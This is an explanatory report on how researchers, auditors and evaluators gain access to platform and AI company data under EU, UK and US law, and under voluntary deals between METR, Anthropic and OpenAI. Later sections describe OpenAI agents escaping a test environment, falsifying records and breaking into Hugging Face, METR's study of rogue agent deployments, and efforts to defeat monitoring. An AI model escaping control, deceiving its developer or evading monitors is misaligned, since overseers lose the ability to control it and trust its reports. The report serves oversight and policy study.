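In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own application failed. Their three-person team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the posts they requested were public but hard to collect through TikTok's faulty research interface. They also wanted internal data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

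They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The Irish regulator, which decides cases about TikTok, found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. All three worked full-time at universities, but the regulator found that they had not proved they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It also found that they had not adequately explained their independence, their security, why they needed the data, or how they would publish results without exposing anyone's personal data.

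The two authors blame themselves for much of this. They applied before the regulators issued guidance, and wrote the application like a research grant proposal. They now think that a university should treat a request as a legal case, with help from its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. That seems right, but it would be expensive for smaller institutions. Two members of this team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so researchers with less preparation could expect to do worse.

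The refusals and delays on this route have so far come from regulators, not platforms. Nobody has yet seen how platforms respond when a coordinator orders them to hand over internal data, or how often they claim that the data is a trade secret.

#### Public data and the fine against X

The public-data route has been open for longer, and some researchers have used it successfully, but approval rates vary widely by company. Bruns reports from another talk that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The same law applies to both companies, so the gap suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on how each company interprets it, although X may have received weaker applications. Some platforms also demand information that Article 40 does not require.

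The Act requires access "without undue delay". Applicants have waited an average of a month and a half for an answer, according to a study cited in Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* and conducted by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. In a policy paper, the institute also describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data during the first year.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 it issued its first decision of this kind, against X, which it counts among its measures to enforce researchers' access to public data. It has also opened several other cases and accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress. Nobody could apply this kind of pressure when Meta closed CrowdTangle, but enforcement is slow and researchers cannot set its timetable. Peers notes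 that courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court, so a researcher whom a platform turns away may have to wait for the Commission.

### Objections from the platforms

Platforms fought these rules while the Commission was writing them. According to Weller, they argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. She replied that the same companies regularly sell data. Those sales show that they can share some data with outsiders under contract, but internal records may be more sensitive than anything they sell.

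Under the rules, applicants who want personal data must comply with EU privacy law, which usually means writing an assessment of the risks to the people concerned. They must have adequate security before they see any data, and the regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions, as a law firm explains on Mondaq.

Researchers can also ask for less data. Suppose the dieting researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gave teenagers unsafe advice. She could ask the company for a total, but she would have to trust its definition of "unsafe". If she received a random sample of 400 relevant conversations, with identifying details removed, she could judge the answers herself. If about 10% were unsafe, her margin of error would be about three percentage points. The company could keep the other conversations, perhaps millions, private.

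The second ground for seeking changes protects trade secrets. A platform cannot simply refuse on that ground, because it has to offer an alternative that would still serve the study. Researchers promise to make their results public, but Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop them from sharing the most sensitive data with anyone outside the team. Other scientists could then read the team's conclusions without being able to check them.

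The Act limits the burden of providing data to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and platforms have to answer requests for internal data only if a regulator has already checked them. Researchers made 49 applications in almost seven months, spread over about 25 services, so the burden on platforms can hardly have been heavy. Universities and the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the platforms, have done much of the work.

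### Does the right cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Weller said ChatGPT received this odd label because the Act has no category for very large AI services and ChatGPT can now search the web.

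About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, roughly three and a half times the threshold. But it is uncertain whether the Act's strictest duties also cover the many conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite Snapchat as a reason the duties might not, since the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see a case for including these conversations, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

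The dieting study could depend on the answer. If the study were about ChatGPT and teenagers asked it for advice without triggering a search, OpenAI might argue that those conversations fall outside Article 40. If the chat function counts, the researcher has a good case in principle, because the Act names harm to minors and to physical health among its risks.

The public-data route would help her less. It gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This route has worked best for social media, but it is weaker for chatbots because they have no public feed and their conversations are mostly private.

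General-purpose models are harder still to fit into the Act. It doesn't cover a developer that sells its model only to other businesses, however capable the model is, because the developer runs neither a platform nor a search engine. The vendor of the retailer's hiring tool would fall outside the Act for the same reason. Researchers can sometimes study a model through a designated service that uses it, as AlgorithmWatch is trying to do with Google. Even then, the company may resist. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images.

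### Data about a model, or the model itself

It is also unclear which of a covered service's data the right includes. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to offer only fixed sets of anonymised totals. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) describes the right more broadly, as covering data on how platforms' systems operate, including their recommendations and algorithms.

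Model weights are numbers that a company holds, so a researcher could argue that they are data. But a developer would almost certainly answer that releasing them endangers its security and trade secrets, and a regulator would have good reason to agree. The Act requires companies to explain their algorithms, but only to regulators. A researcher is more likely to obtain usage records, the results of internal tests or a log of complaints. Those would suit a study of what a chatbot has done to its users, but a search for a hidden objective requires access to the model itself, and a right to data does not include a right to run experiments on it.

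A comparable rule for AI developers would therefore have to cover access to the system as well as data about it. It could list what researchers may request, such as samples of conversations, internal test results and the ability to query a named version of the model, while letting the company keep the weights on its own servers. It would also need a different threshold, because one based on user numbers suits harm that spreads through a popular service but would miss a dangerous model that its developer never releases. A threshold based on capability or computing power, like the one in California's law, would cover such a model.

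Speed also matters more for AI. The first decision on an Article 40 application can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, which is roughly the time between major models in an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. After the full 175 working days, the model that prompted the request might be two generations old. Researchers could still learn from records of past harm and test the old model, but only if the developer had kept the records and the model still ran. A rule for developers would need to make them preserve both from the day a researcher applies.

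## What must companies show an auditor under audit laws?

Under Article 40, researchers request a company's data and wait for a regulator to decide, whereas an audit law requires the company itself to find an examiner, open its records and usually publish something about the result. How much information this produces depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can demand, what the public can see, and what happens if the company refuses.

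### The financial auditor's powers

Lawmakers have worked on these questions for company accounts for more than a century. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders normally appoint a public company's auditor, although directors usually propose the firm. The auditor has a right to see the company's books "at all times" and can require explanations from any officer or employee. People who held those positions during the period in question must also answer, as must outsiders who hold the company's records, such as a bookkeeping firm.

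Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. Refusing to answer is punishable only by a fine of at most £1,000, but an auditor who can't get necessary information has to say so in the audit report, which lenders and investors read. Directors also have to declare each year that, as far as they know, the auditor is not missing any relevant information, and that they have taken steps to make sure of it. This gives them a reason to ask their own staff what the auditor has not seen, so a law about outside access also encourages internal escalation.

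The United States likewise prohibits executives from misleading auditors. Its Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

The British Act does not force anyone to hand over legally privileged material, and auditors do not always use the powers they have. The audit firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Auditors also need to check a company's answers with third parties.

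### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the fullest test so far of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

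Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its guidance on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects or highly scores people of each sex and race, and the ratio of each group's rate to the highest. The law sets no minimum ratio. A retailer whose tool had a ratio of 0.70 for one group could publish that figure and keep using the tool under Local Law 144, though it might be violating anti-discrimination laws.

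#### Getting data from the vendor

The law places duties on employers but not on the vendors that build the tools, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about the consequences. Employers and their auditors had to persuade vendors to release data, and the vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive records. Two interviewees said confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors were an obstacle. Another called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and had to press it hard for the data. Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after early results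 showed a problem.

Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men, because about half the US population is. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that auditors often inferred them from applicants' names.

Auditors could also choose data that made a client look better. One said it would be easy to pick records that gave "stellar results", but that they would never do it. The published summary must explain where the data came from, so a reader might notice that it covers an unusually short period, but would not notice if the auditor had left out unfavorable records without saying so.

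An employer can also use an audit of data pooled from several employers, if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. This helps employers with few applicants, but pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. At nine of them, the tool selects half of each group. At the tenth, a retailer, it selects 500 men and 350 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. In the pooled data, the tool selects 50% of men and 48.5% of women, a ratio of 0.97. The retailer can publish 0.97 as its own audit result.

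#### What outsiders could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents roughly five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The missing reports do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have hidden the report in an obscure place or still been looking for an auditor. Many could have decided that the law did not cover them, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties if their managers use its scores differently. Outsiders can identify only the employers that comply, an uncertainty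 that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

Employers also had a reason to stay silent. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. Publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more, and no federal body had promised to protect employers that published audits under a local law. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but it is equally possible that employers with worse results kept them private.

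*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger search, found 44 reports covering 116 audits published up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no central collection. Employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved it properly.

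Most of these audits also appeared to meet the four-fifths rule, but many lacked demographic data for some applicants. Employers have to publish the number of these applicants, but the ratios leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing data could often hide a failure to meet the rule. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.84, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women in that group, the true ratio would be 0.396 / 0.50, or about 0.79, and the tool would fail.

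#### An agency that waited for complaints

According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, so enforcement depended on complaints. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

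A small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because the department asks complainants to name the tool and its type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. Many complaints may also never have reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the New York State Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% did not reach the department.

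The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, also repeated the department's own checks. Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found one. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise it lacked. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

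Enforcement may improve. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. But the threat of enforcement could also lead companies to keep more information confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, to fix any gaps before they become liabilities.

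### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the Act excludes some firms, such as those that have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the past 12 months and those that have audited it for ten years in a row.

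Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much stronger right to information than New York's law does. The platform must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer oral or written questions. It must not hamper the audit or try to influence it unduly. The platform holds most of the records itself, whereas New York's law places the duty on a customer of the company that holds them. An Article 37 auditor also has far better access than a researcher using Article 40, but has the narrower task of checking whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

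The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. After any opinion that is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will do, and it must justify rejecting any recommendation. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but must send the full report to the regulators. Some audit laws do not require publication. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) criticises this because it slows the growth of public knowledge about how auditors should work.

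A platform that obstructs its auditor breaks the Act and risks the same fine as for any other breach. ChatGPT is now a designated search engine, so OpenAI will have to commission these audits too, though they may not cover conversations that don't involve search.

### Evaluators and regulators in the EU

For the most capable models, the EU relies on outside evaluators whom the developer invites and on a regulator with its own powers. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

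The code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these standards to their own three levels of access, which range from queries to a full view of the model's internal values. The code does not settle disagreements between developers and evaluators over which standard applies. Under AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluations, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics under test. This is easier to apply because the access required depends on what is being tested.

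If this fails, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer under the AI Act, and can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can ask for access, including to the source code, through a research interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

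This is the only arrangement described here in which the company does not choose its examiner. However, the AI Office has to decide that a model deserves attention, and it may not learn of a problem unless the developer, a whistleblower or an outside researcher reports it. The Act does not require the Office to publish its evaluation findings, so the public may learn little unless the case ends in a penalty.

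### Audit and reporting duties in the United States

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has not passed a similar requirement, although some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies, as Goyal and colleagues note. New York City's experience suggests that Illinois will have to define the auditor's access clearly before the first audits begin. Frontier developers hold most of their own records, so their auditors should seldom need records from a vendor the law doesn't cover.

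California's SB 53 does not require an audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing certain models. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company pays any penalty, which for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. Under the British law on financial audits, a person who misleads the auditor can go to prison, which is likely to worry an executive more.

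#### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A report could prompt an official to ask for more information. But Goyal and colleagues found that the Act defines these incidents too narrowly to cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe that meets the Act's high threshold. The break-in did not physically hurt anyone, and nothing suggests that it caused a billion dollars in damage. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it.

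This part of the definition came closest to covering the incident, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and falsified some of their records. They were taking a test of hacking ability, which was not obviously designed to produce deception. But METR and Redwood found few attempts to deceive people, and officials might have struggled to show that the risk of a catastrophe had risen. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition, and an official who receives no report has little reason to question that judgement.

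New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because its text closely follows California's, the law might not cover a similar break-in, which could then go unreported despite the shorter deadline.

A high threshold is defensible because developers would otherwise flood a small office with minor faults. But a law could put serious near misses in a separate category, with a shorter form and confidential treatment. Similarly, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other US aviation staff since the 1970s. Under such a rule, an official might have learned of the May sightings of OpenAI's agents on the internet before the attack.

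### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Even when the law requires companies to show auditors information, two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims.

| Level | What it offers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
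| 1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
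| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers who see only a summary distinguish "no problem found" at Level 1 from the same finding at Level 3. They could also mislead customers who treated Level 1 as a mark of safety, because a company that withheld a damaging document might well pass at that level. Making it an offence to mislead the auditor would give some protection against this now, while researchers work on the methods that Levels 3 and 4 need.

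Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could punish poor auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient firm, and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. New York City shows why such a body could be useful. The interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study disagreed about whether an auditor could also advise a client. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer, even though the city's guidance is that an auditor who works for the employer is not independent.

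AI systems also change faster than annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if those conditions stopped being true. For example, a finding that a chatbot's safeguards work would lapse if the developer replaced the underlying model. A law that requires one audit a year has this effect only if it also requires the company to report such changes to its auditor.

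### A government framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework was expected to set rules for government access up to 30 days before release, including on confidentiality and security, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Officials finished it around the start of August but planned to show it only to participating companies. The order does not require them to publish it.

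The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and to learn which companies took part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers because makers of open models would not know the framework's contents.

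The government refused on 30 October to release the records, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's list of what it withheld, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

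The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security, that it took the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists, and that it cannot separate out any part for release. The first two could be good reasons to withhold some details, such as how officials test a model's hacking abilities. They are weaker reasons to withhold the whole framework, including any lines on what a company must provide and what happens if it doesn't. Until a court orders the framework's release or officials agree to it, nobody outside the process can tell whether it gives government testers more than an ordinary evaluator gets, or whether a company has complied with it.

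### What makes a company answer

The table compares the arrangements whose terms are public and give an examiner access.

| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | What the examiner may demand | What becomes public | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British financial audit | Shareholders, usually on directors' advice | All books, and explanations from staff and others who hold records | The auditor's report, including any failure to get information | A small fine and a damaging report; prison for misleading the auditor |
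| Local Law 144 | The employer | Nothing from the vendor by right | A summary of ratios on the employer's website | Nothing for the vendor; a daily fine if the employer uses an unaudited tool |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | The audit report, minus confidential material | An explanation in the report; a fine of up to 6% of turnover |
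| EU code of practice | The developer | "Appropriate" access | No guaranteed publication of the evaluator's full report | Possible action by the AI Office |
| AI Office evaluation | The AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model | No duty to publish the evaluation | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main difference between New York's law and Article 37 is that New York's does not bind the vendors, who hold the evidence. If they had the same duty as a bookkeeping firm under British law, the retailer's auditor could demand the tool's records directly, and the vendor could not use a confidentiality agreement to refuse. Letting companies choose their own auditors does not explain why New York's law produced so little, because platforms under Article 37 do the same. That choice matters more for how rigorously an auditor investigates once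 it has access.

A company should also not be the only judge of whether the law applies. New York employers can decide that a score carries too little weight for the law to apply, and a developer in California can decide that an incident was not critical enough to report. Neither decision leaves a public record. A simple remedy is to require the company to file a short statement of its reasons, which officials could sample and check. In New York, much of the "null compliance" would then come with a stated reason.

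Britain's £1,000 fine for refusing to give an auditor information would not deter any large company, but the company might still cooperate because a report that the auditor could not get the necessary records could worry its lenders. AI companies will face that pressure only if customers, insurers or government buyers insist on a complete audit. Until they do, the law has to supply the pressure, either with fines on the scale of the EU's or by banning the use of unaudited systems. New York chose a ban, but its agency could not tell which employers were ignoring it.

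## How does structured disclosure work, and who controls publication?

What outsiders learn about the internal work of American frontier developers still depends mostly on voluntary agreements, because Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028. Many of these agreements use structured disclosure, in which the company gives an examiner information in a set format, often by answering set questions, and the two agree on rules for confidential material. Those rules also determine how much of what the examiner learns becomes public.

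### Questions the company answers itself

The simplest kind of structured disclosure is a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked OpenAI whether it had commissioned outside tests of a model before release, and if so, who had tested it and for what. OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes and with private groups including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it had given testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release.

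An outsider can check part of that answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an April 2025 evaluation of o3 and a smaller model, done in partnership with OpenAI. But OpenAI also said it reports testers' findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, and readers cannot tell which findings it left out.

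Standard questions make a vague answer easier to spot. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the transparency index, asks what methods the company used to acquire its training data. The entry for o3 and o4-mini quotes a system card, which mentions public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. The answer scored zero. The passage describes broadly where the data came from but hardly explains how OpenAI got it. Someone who read only the system card might not have noticed the gap.

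An evaluator who can also test the model depends less on the company's answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long unsupervised tasks. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. These tests can show what a model does, but the evaluator still needs the company to explain how it trained the model and how it monitors it.

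### A confidential report with an outside reader

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has shown outside reviewers more than it publishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers an early trial of this kind of review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR thought the trial came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not have held up if a company had tried to game the review.

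A reviewer can find faults in a company's reasoning without checking whether its data is genuine. METR (2026) did so with Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

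One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks ten employees, chosen at random, whether a model could do their job, and all ten say no. With 95% confidence, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) of its workforce would say yes. If one of the ten had said yes, that limit would rise to about 39%.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on material Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this material in other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave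 it out.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the underlying data supported it, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

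For the other section, METR had the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private report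 to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it presented a close and uncertain judgement as settled. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version alone, which is a strong argument for letting an outsider read both versions.

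### The same request to four companies

A review of one company doesn't show whether others have the same problems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

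1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The company approved which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report on all four. A week before publication it sent them a draft, as a notice rather than a request for approval.

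METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop. It could test the models' abilities, but it relied more on the companies' disclosures to learn how they used and monitored the models. However, one of its staff had also tried to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring.

None of the four companies could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could withdraw without explanation any time before it approved its disclosures. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were embarrassing, readers would not have known. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were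 removed without a note.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have made them more willing to take part, but it removed one of the main benefits of asking several companies for the same information. A customer or regulator cannot use such a report to find out which developer monitors its agents worst.

### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

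The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent a leak, but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly. Because there are few qualified evaluators, a ban would make evaluations harder to staff, especially if it applied to whole organisations and not just individuals.

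Leaks are a reasonable concern because evaluators can be targets too. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Knowing how much computing power a training run used, for example, would help a rival, but it could also help an evaluator explain why a model had improved so quickly.

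In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish. With firms new to the work, it reserves the right to check and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. According to OpenAI, it was not seeking to sign off on entire reports, and evaluators would be free to disclose any large cuts it made.

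### The terms that followed

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide what they can publish.

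EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR staff; other evaluators on different terms | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
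| Scope and access | Access like an employee's for METR; less for the others | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions of METR's reports | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay or veto | No veto over METR's reports; more limited publication rights for the others | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
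| Payment | None to METR; Anthropic pays Faculty | None to METR |

METR seems to have the widest access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has given access to more organisations under one announcement. Having several evaluators reduces the risk that one organisation's mistakes or loyalties go unnoticed. But if each evaluator has its own scope, they could all miss a problem that no single scope fully covers.

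Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In September, it named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The news site that published Stan's article reported in an earlier headline that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had said evaluation should not work this way. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep that client happy.

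### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

The hardest test so far of confidential access came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before, and how much of the change is due to AI helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right sounds broader than the "narrow" redactions in Anthropic's October terms, but METR had started the work two months before Anthropic announced those terms.

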